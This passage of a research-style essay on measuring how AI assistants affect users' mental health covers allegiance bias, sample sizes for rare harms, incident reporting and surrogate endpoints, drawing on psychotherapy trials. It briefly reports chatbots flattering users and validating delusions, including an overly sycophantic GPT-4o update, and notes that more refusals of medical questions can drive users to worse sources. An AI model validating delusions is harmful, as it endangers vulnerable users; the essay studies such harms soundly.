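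Later estimates are much lower. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.26 between allegiance and results. Squaring it gives 7% of the variance, about a tenth of the 1999 figure. The correlation was similar across treatments, patients and ways of rating allegiance, but it depended on who did the meta-analysis. A blog post about the study, *allegiance effects* (2016), reports that reviewers who believed in allegiance bias were more likely to find it.

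A correlation does not measure how far allegiance might shift a trial's result. Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues came closer to measuring this in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (2015). They checked 240 trials from 30 Cochrane meta-analyses for signs of allegiance, such as an author who had developed the therapy or had trained or supervised the therapists. Within each meta-analysis, they compared trials with these signs to trials without them. They reported the results as ratios of odds, which convert to standard deviations as follows.

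| Trials compared | Extra benefit when a researcher had an allegiance, in SD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.28 |
| Researcher had developed the therapy | 0.17 | 0.04 to 0.30 |
| Researcher had developed it and also trained or supervised the therapists | 0.48 | 0.08 to 0.89 |
| CBT only | 0.04 | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| Nobody checked how therapists delivered the treatment | 0.24 | 0.01 to 0.47 |
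| Somebody checked | −0.01 | −0.26 to 0.25 |

An extra 0.15 SD is half the benefit of therapy over ordinary care. But in 12 of the 30 meta-analyses, the trials without an allegiant researcher had the better results. The intervals for the smaller groups also overlap, so chance could explain why allegiance appeared to matter less in trials that checked how therapists worked. These trials compared therapy with control groups such as waitlists. Allegiance could have a larger effect in a trial of two therapies, because a researcher can deliver the rival therapy badly, which is hardly possible with a waitlist.

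The most recent evidence is mixed. Schünemann and colleagues studied 50 trials that compared humanistic therapies, which emphasise empathy and the client's own experience, with other approaches. They scored the allegiance of each trial's researchers, therapists, trainers and supervisors. They found no allegiance to the humanistic therapy in most trials, and the therapy was a bona fide treatment in only about half. They expected these disadvantages to explain why humanistic therapy did worse, but allegiance made a significant difference to only two of five outcomes. They concluded that there was no clear evidence of an allegiance effect.

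Their figures are more consistent with an effect than this conclusion suggests. At follow-up, the rival therapies outperformed humanistic therapy on symptoms by 0.37 SD in trials with an allegiance against it and by 0.16 SD in the others (p = 0.04). At the end of treatment, the leads were 0.32 and 0.13 SD (p = 0.14). The gap is about 0.2 SD at both points, although only the follow-up result is significant. But the team ran dozens of tests, so a single p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence.

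Readers of a trial usually have to work out the researchers' allegiance for themselves. Dragioti's team also examined disclosure, using 146 meta-analyses. The National Elf Service's *Researcher allegiance* explains that they searched each trial's text for signs of allegiance and, if the text was unclear, checked its references for earlier papers in which the same investigators had reported that the therapy worked. They found allegiance in 793 of 1,025 trials. Investigators had disclosed it in only 25 of those, and only one trial had controlled for it.

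### Does allegiance follow from good results?

All these figures are correlations, and researchers do not acquire their preferences at random. Leykin and DeRubeis raised this objection in *Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research* (2009). Suppose therapy A really is better than therapy B. Early trials will tend to show it, researchers will come to prefer A as a result, and their later trials will again find A better. Allegiance then predicts the results without having biased any of them. Researchers who prefer A may also deliver it unusually well because they know it best. Correcting the results for allegiance would then remove a real difference. In *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research*, Berman and Reich similarly insist on separating a possible confound from a proven cause.

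If allegiance only reflects which therapy is better, it should not predict results when the therapies work equally well. To test this objection, Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, collected 29 comparisons between equally effective versions of trauma-focused therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. Allegiance still explained 12% of the variance in results.

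This is good evidence of bias but not conclusive. The inference depends on the versions being equally effective, and they may have differed slightly in ways the researchers had noticed. The team also inferred allegiance from the research reports, which researchers write after they know the results, so a good result could have made a report sound more partisan. Bruce Wampold was on the team, and his common-factor theory makes bias a convenient explanation for any difference between therapies.

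Two other findings are hard to explain if researchers simply favor the therapies that work better. *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (2011), which covers 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or PTSD, found that allegiance predicted results more strongly in trials with weaker methods. If allegiance only reflected real differences between therapies, the link should be at least as clear in better trials, which measure those differences more accurately. The other finding concerns a technique developed by the psychologist Donald Meichenbaum, in which patients learn to talk to themselves more helpfully. *Biases in research*, by Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis in which the technique did better in Meichenbaum's own trials than in other people's, while the placebo treatments did considerably worse. Meichenbaum's skill with the technique could explain its better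 results, but it wouldn't explain the worse placebo results.

Allegiance does not always distort a trial. *Allegiance Bias and Therapist Effects* (Wilson, Wilfley and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial of three treatments for binge eating at several sites whose investigators favoured different treatments. The trial found no evidence that a treatment's relative success depended on the site. However, detecting such a pattern takes many more patients than comparing treatments overall, so the trial could have missed a modest bias.

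Allegiance therefore probably causes some of the differences between trials, though far less than 69% of them. The objection is weaker for assistants than for therapies. A company usually prefers its new model before anyone has measured outcomes for users, so its preference cannot have come from good outcomes, though it could have come from good results on tests of behaviour.

### How a preference gets into a trial

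In *How to prove that your therapy is effective* (2015), Cuijpers and Cristea give mock advice to therapists who are sure their therapy works and just need a trial to prove it. They tell these therapists to have a strong allegiance to the therapy, raise participants' hopes, keep the sample small and compare the therapy with a waitlist instead of an existing treatment. If the trial still fails, the therapists can leave it unpublished and wait for a better one. A company with a mental health app could follow this advice with almost no changes.

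When a trial does include a rival treatment, researchers can weaken it. Leichsenring and colleagues describe a trial that compared CBT with psychodynamic therapy for adolescents with PTSD. The protocol did not allow the psychodynamic therapists to address the trauma directly, although established psychodynamic treatments for PTSD do address it. The therapists had to concentrate instead on an "unresolved conflict", such as dependence versus independence. Advocates of other therapies may also put rival treatments at a disadvantage. In a trial of marital therapy, the manual for insight-oriented therapy included general supportive techniques that the manual for behavioural therapy left out. Four years later, fewer couples had divorced in the insight-oriented group than in the behavioural group.

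The simplest weak comparator for an assistant is a rival with a badly written prompt. A company could instruct a model to be curt and impersonal, compare it with its own product and report that users of its product felt better. Such a trial could show that curtness is bad for people, but not how the product compares with competing products, which are not instructed to be curt. A company could also choose an outdated competitor. GPT-4o reinforced delusions so often in Transluce's simulations that almost any current assistant would look safe beside it. Even a current rival may be at a disadvantage if researchers test it through the developer API, without the system prompt, memory and safeguards that its ordinary users have.

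Unequal training has a similar effect. In the PTSD trial, the CBT therapists had five days of training from Edna Foa, a world expert on the disorder, while the psychodynamic therapists had two days with one of the study's authors. Leichsenring and colleagues also criticise a trial for borderline personality disorder in which the same therapists delivered both cognitive therapy and the supportive therapy it was compared with. All the therapists had diplomas in CBT, and they attended three two-day workshops on cognitive therapy but had only ten hours of role-play for supportive therapy.

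An AI assistant's performance depends partly on the work put into its prompt. Cachia and colleagues report that psychologists wrote the prompts for Flourish and refined them repeatedly with other researchers and clinicians. If researchers compared an app like that with a rival whose prompt was written in an afternoon, they would partly be measuring the difference in effort. What participants hear about a product also affects the results. The students who received Flourish learned that it was a "science-based well-being app", which was likely to raise their hopes.

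Researchers also choose what to measure and when, and both choices can affect the result. A company that has trained its model to discourage emotional dependence will want to measure dependence, and may not think to measure whether users feel abandoned. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions' lead in engagement shrank over time, so a company selling a warm assistant would benefit from ending a trial early.

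Such choices can affect a result even when researchers have good reasons for them. Fang and colleagues first measured emotional dependence after participants had used the chatbot for a week, presumably because people cannot report depending on something they have never used. Their analysis adjusted for that first score, so it would miss much of any difference that arose in the first week.

Researchers can emphasise the results they like once the data are in. The borderline trial found no significant difference on its main outcome. The researchers ran 39 significance tests, of which six favoured cognitive therapy, and concluded that cognitive therapy had shown earlier and more lasting benefits on some measures. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 39 tests, but the outcomes were related, so a chance difference between the patient groups could have produced several of the six.

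Companies can publish selectively on a much larger scale because they routinely run private A/B tests, in which they randomly give different users different versions of a product, and they need not publish the results. If a company tests 20 new versions that are no better for users than the old one, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will do significantly better in its test, and the company can publish that result. Leichsenring and colleagues cite a study of antidepressants in which the average effect was 0.37 SD in published trials and 0.15 SD in unpublished ones. Researchers could make that comparison because drug companies had submitted both kinds of trial to the US regulator. Outsiders have no similar record of A/B tests. A company could also find that a version harms users and withdraw it without telling anyone, so others could repeat the mistake.

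### Declared ties in trials of assistants

The trial by Fang and colleagues had eleven authors, four at OpenAI and seven at the MIT Media Lab. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the researchers could not have favored it by weakening a competing product. But they wrote the prompts for the "neutral" and "engaging" voices. The neutral voice failed to offer support in an average of 12.6% of its messages, according to automated ratings, compared with 8.3% for the engaging voice. If users of the engaging voice had done better, this difference in support could have been part of the reason.

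When Fang and colleagues adjusted for the time each person spent with the chatbot, users of either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than users of text. Without that adjustment, the groups did not differ significantly. The adjustment is questionable because the voices led people to talk for longer, and adjusting for a consequence of the treatment can create or hide a difference.

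None of this shows that OpenAI's involvement biased the results. The researchers prominently reported the link between heavier use and worse outcomes, which was unfavorable to the company. But the design did limit how unfavorable the results could be. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it could not show whether ChatGPT leaves people worse off than no chatbot at all. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

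The ties in the Flourish trial are closer. Two of its six authors are employees and directors of the company, and a third advises it and owns shares. The remaining three, who declared no conflicts, led recruitment and data collection at the three colleges. It is a good sign that the team registered its hypotheses in advance, published its data and code, and reported the outcomes on which the app had no significant effect. The waitlist is a bigger reason for caution than the shares, because comparing the app with a waitlist would have made it look better than it is even if nobody involved had owned shares.

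Academics who expect chatbots to do harm have allegiances too. Someone who has warned for years about flattering AI has a reputation at stake, and a trial that finds no effect is harder to publicize. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics and a neutral version that made any harm from flattery easier to find. Kirk and colleagues estimated additional dependency with a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. Both choices are defensible in research meant to find out whether a harm exists, but critics would have pointed out equivalent choices by a company trying to show that its product was beneficial. Both teams also reported results that don't support a pessimistic view, including no detectable effect on average emotional well-being.

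### Why a larger sample does not remove the bias

Suppose assistant B leaves its users 0.05 SD better off than assistant A. The company that makes A runs a trial, and a slightly clumsy prompt for B, together with a convenient choice of outcome, shifts the result by 0.10 SD in A's favour. That is a modest bias, less than the 0.15 SD that Dragioti and colleagues found on average. The trial's expected result is

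0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 SD in favour of A

The trial will therefore tend to pick the wrong assistant, and adding participants makes this more likely.

| People per group | 95% interval extends either side by | Trials that find A significantly better | Trials whose interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 393 | 0.14 SD | 10% | 71% |
| 1,570 | 0.07 SD | 29% | 20% |
| 6,280 | 0.035 SD | 80% | Almost none |
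| 39,000 | 0.014 SD | Almost all | Almost none |

A small trial's confidence interval is usually wide enough to include the right answer. But with 39,000 people per group, the company can be almost certain of getting a highly significant result in favour of the worse product.

The typical error of such a trial combines chance and bias:

√(2/*n* + 0.10²)

As *n* grows, 2/*n* approaches zero and the error approaches 0.10 SD, which is also the standard error of an unbiased trial with 200 people per group. A biased trial of a million users is therefore no more accurate, on average, than an unbiased trial of 400.

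If B's maker ran the trial with an equal bias in its own favour, B would correctly come out ahead, but by 0.15 SD, three times its true lead. Averaging the two companies' results would give the true figure of 0.05 SD, but only because the biases in this example are equal and opposite. Pooling several trials by the same company would not remove the bias, since the trials would probably share it.

### Which remedies work against which bias

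Preregistration, in which researchers publish their planned outcomes and analyses before they see the data, works best against selective reporting, because researchers can't easily promote six favourable results out of 39 without readers noticing. It does not prevent a weak comparison group. Leichsenring and colleagues point out that if the protocol describes a poor version of the rival therapy, researchers can follow it faithfully, meet every reporting guideline and still run an unfair trial. Preregistration would make A/B tests more credible only if companies registered all of them, including those they never meant to publish.

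To prevent an unfair comparison, researchers with opposed views can run the trial together, which is called adversarial collaboration. Each side sets up the treatment it believes in, and both agree on the outcomes in advance. Leichsenring and colleagues consider this the best control on allegiance at the design stage, though they could point to only a few examples in psychotherapy. The alternative is to use researchers with no preference. Leichsenring and colleagues say the American trial of depression treatments by Elkin and colleagues did this.

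In a trial of two assistants, each company could choose the model version and settings for its own product and confirm that participants received it as configured. This would prevent bad prompts and outdated models from skewing the comparison. But the companies also share some interests. Both would be happy with a trial that had no comparison group without an assistant, or that measured satisfaction and ignored dependence. The collaboration should therefore include researchers who expect assistants to do harm, and give them a say in what the trial measures.

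Independent analysis is easier to arrange. The company gives the data to outside statisticians, who ideally do not know which group had which assistant until they have finished. Several teams can also analyse the same data separately. If they had done this with the data from Fang and colleagues, some would probably have adjusted for time spent and others not, and readers would have seen how much the results depended on that choice. Independent analysts cannot fix a trial that compared the assistant with a poor rival or never measured the outcome that mattered, and they can work only with the data they receive.

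In blinded outcome rating, the person who judges how a participant is doing does not know which treatment the participant received. This works well for clinical interviews and for deciding whether a hospital admission was related to mental health. But most trials of assistants rely on questionnaires in which participants rate themselves, so the ratings are blinded only if participants do not know which assistant they have.

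Better disclosure would also help. Leichsenring and colleagues want reports to state whether any author developed or advocated each treatment, who trained the therapists and whether the treatments were comparable in length and intensity. Reports on assistants could similarly state who wrote each prompt, how much it was tested and why the researchers chose that version of the rival model. If researchers publish the exact prompts and model versions, sceptical readers can try the supposedly inferior assistant and judge whether it had a fair chance, at least until its maker withdraws the model. Readers of a therapy trial can't make the same check, because they can't rerun the sessions to see whether the therapists were adequately trained.

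## Rare severe harms

Even a perfectly neutral trial could miss the harms people fear most, such as a suicide attempt or psychotic episode in which a chatbot played a part. These events are so rare that they barely change an average, as in the earlier example of 20 extra psychotic episodes among a million users.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on how to assess chatbots' safety, describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. A trial's average might leave these people out, because someone in hospital is unlikely to fill in the final questionnaire. Researchers therefore have to count severe events separately and compare the share of people affected in each group.

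Random assignment removes the need to judge whether a chatbot caused a particular suicide attempt. Two large groups given the same assistant would have nearly the same number of attempts, so if they are given different assistants and one group has clearly more, the assistant is the likely cause. However, the groups have to be very large.

### The sample size for a rare event

The calculation works as it does for averages, with proportions in place of scores. Suppose a share *p*₁ of assistant A's users and a share *p*₂ of assistant B's users suffer the harm. With *n* people per group, the standard error of the difference is √([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*). For 80% power, the true difference must again be 2.80 standard errors, so

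*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. If 1 in 1,000 of A's users attempt suicide during the trial and half as many of B's do, then

*n* = 7.85 × (0.0009990 + 0.0004998) / 0.0005² ≈ 47,000

| Rate with assistant A | Reduction with assistant B | People per group | Expected events in both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
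| 1 in 100 | One half | 4,700 | 70 |
| 1 in 1,000 | One half | 47,000 | 71 |
| 1 in 10,000 | One half | 471,000 | 71 |
| 1 in 10,000 | One tenth | 15 million | 2,800 |

The last column shows that power depends on the number of events. About 70 events are enough to detect a halving of the harm rate, however rare the harm is, but the trial has to be big enough or long enough to produce them. If 1 in 10,000 people suffer the harm each month, following participants for a year instead of a month cuts the required size from 471,000 people per group to about 39,000, provided they keep using the assistant they were given.

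Assuming a halving is also optimistic, because most severe events would happen whichever assistant people used. In the earlier example, A causes 30 psychotic episodes per million users and B causes 10. If nobody had an episode for any other reason, a trial would need about 785,000 people per group. But if another 300 people per million would have had one anyway, the rates become 330 and 310 per million, a difference of only 6%, and the trial needs about 12.6 million people per group.

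Only a company that randomised which users received each of its releases could reach such numbers, and it would still have to find out which users were hospitalised.

### What it means to see no events

Most trials of assistants are so small that they will probably record no severe events at all. It is tempting to read that as evidence of safety, but a simple calculation shows how weak the evidence is. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* people all escape the harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is about e^(−*np*). This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. With no events among *n* people, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is therefore

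3 / *n*

By the rule of three, if no events occur among n people, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n. The generative version of Woebot had 81 users, and seeing no events in a group that size is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%. With 2,000 people the limit is 1.5 per 1,000, which would mean 1,500 cases among a million users. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 requires observing no events among 30,000 people.

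The limit applies only to the trial period and to people like those enrolled, and the Woebot trial excluded those most at risk of suicide. The rule also holds only if researchers would have learned of any event that happened.

### How often crises appear in conversations

To plan a trial, researchers need to know roughly how common the harm is. The best-known estimates are those OpenAI published for ChatGPT in October 2025.

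| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes less explicit signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some users belong in more than one row. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but did not revise the shares. If the shares had stayed the same, about 630,000 people a week would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.35 million signs of suicidal planning.

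These numbers are rough, because automated systems make many mistakes when they look for something rare. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. Suppose that 500 users in a million are planning suicide, and that a system catches 450 of them but also flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1,450 people, or 0.145%, which is almost exactly OpenAI's figure, but fewer than a third of them would be real cases. The system would also miss people who gave the chatbot no sign of their plans.

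The estimates count people whose conversations with ChatGPT contain signs of a crisis, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many were in crisis before they opened the app, and the conversation may have helped some of them. A safer assistant could have a higher count if people trusted it enough to mention suicidal thoughts that they would have hidden from another one. Converting the weekly share into a yearly one also requires knowing how often the same people reappear. Over a year, 0.15% a week could mean 0.15% of users if they are the same people every week, or nearly 8% if they are always different.

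Searching health records comes closer to counting harm. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, 2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They looked for AI-related words in clinicians' notes from December 2022 to April 2026, then read the matching notes for patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. The notes described chatbot use that made psychosis worse in 28 patients, or 0.013% of the 215,712. Raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these patients and had set off new symptoms in three who had previously been healthy.

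Bergson and colleagues' Vanderbilt figure of 0.013% is the share of psychiatric patients whose clinicians noted a harmful chatbot interaction at some point in more than three years. OpenAI's estimates are shares of ChatGPT users and messages in a single week. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges with" OpenAI's, but because the figures measure different things, their similarity is not evidence that either is right. The Vanderbilt figure is probably too low, since clinicians can only record chatbot use that they hear about. If it were accurate, a trial would need about 360,000 psychiatric patients per group to detect a halving of that rate.

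The wider literature doesn't supply better rates. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers 119 articles found by November 2025. It lists 22 types of risk and harm, from suicidality and psychosis to data mining and an oversupply of chatbots. But the list comes from 32 conceptual articles, and its counts show how many articles mention each type. Thirteen mention data security and nine mention severe psychiatric cases, which indicates what writers worry about rather than what happens to users.

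Diel and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear how often these harms occur and how much they affect people. Of the seven articles on "AI psychosis", six were conceptual and the other tested chatbots with simulated prompts. They write in their limitations section that they found no randomised trials, but their results include the one by Fang and colleagues, which was far too small to study psychiatric emergencies.

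### How often psychotherapy patients get worse

Psychotherapy researchers have long studied a less extreme harm called deterioration, which usually means a worsening beyond measurement error. *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents*, a meta-analysis by Cuijpers's group, found that 6% of young patients deteriorated during therapy, compared with 13% in control groups. *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* found that adults who took online CBT courses without a therapist, which is closer to using an assistant, also deteriorated less often than control groups (odds ratio 0.62, interval 0.46 to 0.83).

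Therapy therefore seems to prevent more deterioration than it causes, but it may still harm some patients. If it spared 9% of patients who would otherwise have deteriorated and made another 2% worse, the rate would fall from 13% to

13 − 9 + 2 = 6%

An assistant that comforts many lonely people but feeds the delusions of a few could look as good in a trial as one that comforts them without doing this harm, because the trial would record only the improvement.

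The deterioration rate also depends heavily on how deterioration is defined. *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy*, a reply to the meta-analysis, estimated that 19% of treated patients and 36% of controls had truly got worse, counting people who worsened only slightly, whom the usual definition treats as unchanged. The rate with therapy triples under this broader definition but remains about half the rate without therapy. So a comparison between two groups can be fairly robust even when researchers disagree about how common the harm is.

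Deterioration rates are much harder to interpret without a control group. *Could negative outcomes of psychotherapies be contributing to the lack …*, an article about the absence of a population-wide benefit from Australia's subsidised therapy programme, reports deterioration in about 10% to 20% of 86,121 episodes of care, and in 0% to 40% of patients across the studies in an official evaluation. Some of those patients would have got worse even without therapy. Deterioration was most common in the mildest cases, perhaps because people with few symptoms have more room to get worse. Most users of a general assistant also have few symptoms, so a high rate of deterioration among them would not be alarming unless it was higher than in a comparison group.

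Trials of psychotherapy have rarely looked for harm systematically. In 2014, Jonsson and colleagues examined 132 trials of psychological treatments and found that only 28 (21%) showed any sign of monitoring individual patients for harm. Therapists' own judgment is not a reliable substitute for monitoring, as *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration* cites research in which therapists were less likely than their patients to recognise that treatment was failing. Researchers who test assistants should ask participants directly about severe events and decide beforehand which events they will count.

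Deterioration is common enough for an ordinary trial to study. The formula for proportions gives a sample of about 750 people per group to detect a fall from 6% to 3%. Detecting that fall would be useful for understanding users' welfare, but two assistants with the same rate of deterioration could still cause different numbers of psychotic episodes.

### Reports, lawsuits and single cases

Drug regulators have the same statistical problem. Companies typically test a new drug on a few thousand people before approval, so a fatal reaction in 1 in 10,000 patients can easily go unseen. Regulators therefore keep collecting evidence after approval. General assistants reached the public without an equivalent approval stage. As of May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any AI chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental disorder, according to *A pragmatic classification framework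 for AI incident monitoring* (2026). But in a December 2025 survey, 32% of American adults said they had used chatbots for health information.

The simplest form of surveillance is to let people report suspected harms. Patients and doctors in Britain do this for medicines through the Yellow Card scheme, and *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), an article on whether AI psychosis should be a separate diagnosis, proposes adapting the scheme to chatbots. The Human Line Project, a support group, already collects such reports through its website. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues analysed 185 of them in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026), 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians identified delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Four reports described a suicide.

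Reports like these can reveal patterns that nobody had thought to test for. The most common theme in the delusions was that the AI was conscious. Among the 86 reports that gave a date, harm most often began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI had introduced memory across conversations that April and had acknowledged that an update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. The timing is worth investigating, but the number of people using chatbots was also growing, and the form opened in August 2025, when harms from that spring and summer would have been fresh in people's minds.

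The reports cannot be used to rank products. ChatGPT appears in 126 reports, Character.AI in 15, Gemini in 8 and Claude in 7, but ChatGPT has far more users than most rivals. The form for relatives listed ChatGPT and Character.AI by name, while anyone reporting Claude or Gemini had to choose "other" and write it in. News coverage of one product would bring in more reports about it even if its users were harmed no more often than users of other products. Morrin and colleagues therefore call their findings "preliminary signal detection" and do not estimate how common the harms are or claim that chatbots caused them.

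Lawsuits are an even more selective record, since they also depend on whether a family finds a lawyer and whether the lawyer expects to win. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a California court had brought mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. A rise in the number of cases would not show that ChatGPT had become more dangerous.

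Unlike a rate, however, a single case can include a record of what the assistant wrote and how the person responded. It can't show what would have happened without the assistant. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Without ChatGPT, she might have told one of them or nobody. Doctors who know a patient well can sometimes judge how a chatbot contributed. In the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, they considered it one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. This is an informed judgement about one person and doesn't indicate how many others are affected.

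### Linked records and case-control studies

To calculate a rate, researchers need to count users as well as harms. For medicines, they can link prescriptions to hospital records and see how many patients on each drug were later admitted. A similar study of assistants would link companies' usage logs to hospital admissions and deaths. It could cover millions of people and would not depend on anyone filing a report, but it would raise serious privacy questions. Bergson and colleagues had only the hospital data, so they could not compare users of one assistant with users of another.

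Linked records would still leave the problem that distressed people may choose different products. Suppose that neither of two assistants has any effect on psychiatric admissions. In a given month, 10 in 10,000 people in distress go into hospital, compared with 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. If 20% of A's users and 5% of B's are in distress, perhaps because A is warmer, the admission rates per 10,000 users are

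A: 0.20 × 10 + 0.80 × 1 = 2.80

B: 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45

A looks almost twice as dangerous as B, although both are harmless. Researchers can adjust for earlier diagnoses, but many people in distress have never seen a doctor about it.

Distressed people may also use the same product differently. In a study of 3,843 adolescents described by Diel and colleagues, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. Diel and colleagues also note that people early in a first psychotic episode often type their strange ideas into search engines. If such people now take those ideas to a chatbot, a burst of heavy use before an admission could be an early symptom of the illness rather than its cause. In the Vanderbilt records, 17 of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use were in their first episode, compared with 3 of the 17 psychotic patients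 whose chatbot use was neutral. Bergson and colleagues suggest that early psychosis makes people vulnerable to chatbots, but their data fit equally well with heavy chatbot use being a symptom of early psychosis.

Linked records would be more convincing when a company changes its model for everyone at once. Researchers could then compare admissions among the same users before and after the update, and people's choice of product could not explain a sudden jump. Another event in the same week still could explain it, and because these admissions are so rare, researchers could detect only a large jump.

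A case-control study needs far fewer people because it starts with the harm. Researchers find, say, 200 people admitted with a first psychotic episode and 800 similar people who were not, and ask which assistant each had been using. If 20% of the patients and 12% of the others had mainly used assistant A, the odds ratio is

(0.20 / 0.80) / (0.12 / 0.88) ≈ 1.8

For a rare event, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two risks, so A's users would have had about 1.8 times the risk of people who mainly used something else. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a trial would have to enrol two million people to observe 200 episodes.

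In a case-control study, people have still chosen their own product, and heavy use may still be an early symptom rather than a cause. Memory is a further problem, because a family searching for an explanation may recall chatbot use that other families have forgotten. Chat logs would solve the memory problem and let researchers compare what the assistant wrote to each person, such as whether it endorsed a delusion.

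Companies hold most of those logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) had to rely on conversations that people volunteered, and it urges companies to share anonymised records of adverse events with independent researchers and health authorities, including worrying conversations that led to no reported harm. A case-control study would need those conversations as much as the ones that ended in harm, because they could show what the assistant did differently when people came through safely.

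## Whether tests of behaviour can stand in for outcomes

Companies mostly judge a new model by testing how it behaves, and infer that people will be better off with an assistant that behaves better. Researchers have to check whether better behaviour does lead to better outcomes.

Medical researchers make the same kind of inference when they use a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. They have learned from serious mistakes when to trust one.

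### What makes a surrogate valid

Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that 20% to 78% of trials use a surrogate as a main outcome, depending on the field and the definition. Surrogates allow shorter, smaller trials, but such trials reveal less about harm.

A valid surrogate needs two kinds of evidence: patients who score better on it should have better outcomes, and treatments that improve it more should also improve outcomes more. Researchers often have only the first kind. A companion guideline, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, gives an example of each. One team justified measuring pulse wave velocity, a sign of stiff arteries, only by its correlation with heart disease and death. Another justified measuring blood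 pressure with a meta-analysis of randomised trials, which gave evidence that changing the surrogate changes the outcome because it linked treatments' effects on blood pressure to their effects on heart disease and death.

In breast cancer, the two kinds of evidence differ widely. Patients whose tumours disappear completely after drug treatment tend to live longer. Yet *Timing and extent of response in colorectal cancer* cites an analysis of randomised trials in which treatments' effects on complete response accounted for only 9% of their effects on long-term prognosis. Perhaps the tumours that disappear were less dangerous to begin with, in which case a drug that makes a few more tumours disappear will save few lives.

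The best-known case of a misleading surrogate is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), in which drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased deaths. People who have many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The CAST researchers first gave each patient a drug, then randomly assigned the patients whose irregular beats it had suppressed to an active drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991).

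Two-thirds of the deaths were due to abnormal heart rhythms, so the drugs apparently suppressed ordinary irregular beats and provoked fatal ones. An update to an assistant could likewise improve a test score while causing harm in another way. Training that makes a model less flattering might also make it colder, and some lonely people might stop using it. A model that refuses more medical questions will give fewer wrong answers, but some users will ask a worse source instead.

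CAST does not show that all surrogates are useless. An imperfect surrogate can still be useful if researchers know how well it predicts the outcome. The statistician Ross Prentice, who gave the first formal definition of a surrogate, required, roughly, that it account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* (Buyse, 2011) suggests that this definition may have made researchers too pessimistic about finding a surrogate.

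### Technique and alliance in psychotherapy

Psychotherapy researchers test therapists' behaviour by having raters listen to recorded sessions and score adherence (how closely the therapist follows the treatment manual) and competence (how skilfully the therapist uses its methods). Many training courses require good scores on both, on the assumption that patients will benefit.

*Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) checked this assumption in 62 studies. It found no significant link between adherence and outcome. Competence was weakly linked to outcome, but only in studies whose analysis ignored that some patients shared a therapist. The table compares these results with those of two earlier reviews the paper describes and those of *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and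 colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis of the alliance between patient and therapist.

| Measure | Review | Correlation with outcome | Share of variation in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Webb and colleagues, 2010 | 0.02 | Under 0.1% |
| Competence | Webb and colleagues, 2010 | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| Competence | Power and colleagues | 0.17 | 3% |
| Competence in CBT | Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues, 2014 | 0.24 | 6% |
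| Competence in CBT, depression outcomes | Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues, 2014 | 0.38 | 14% |
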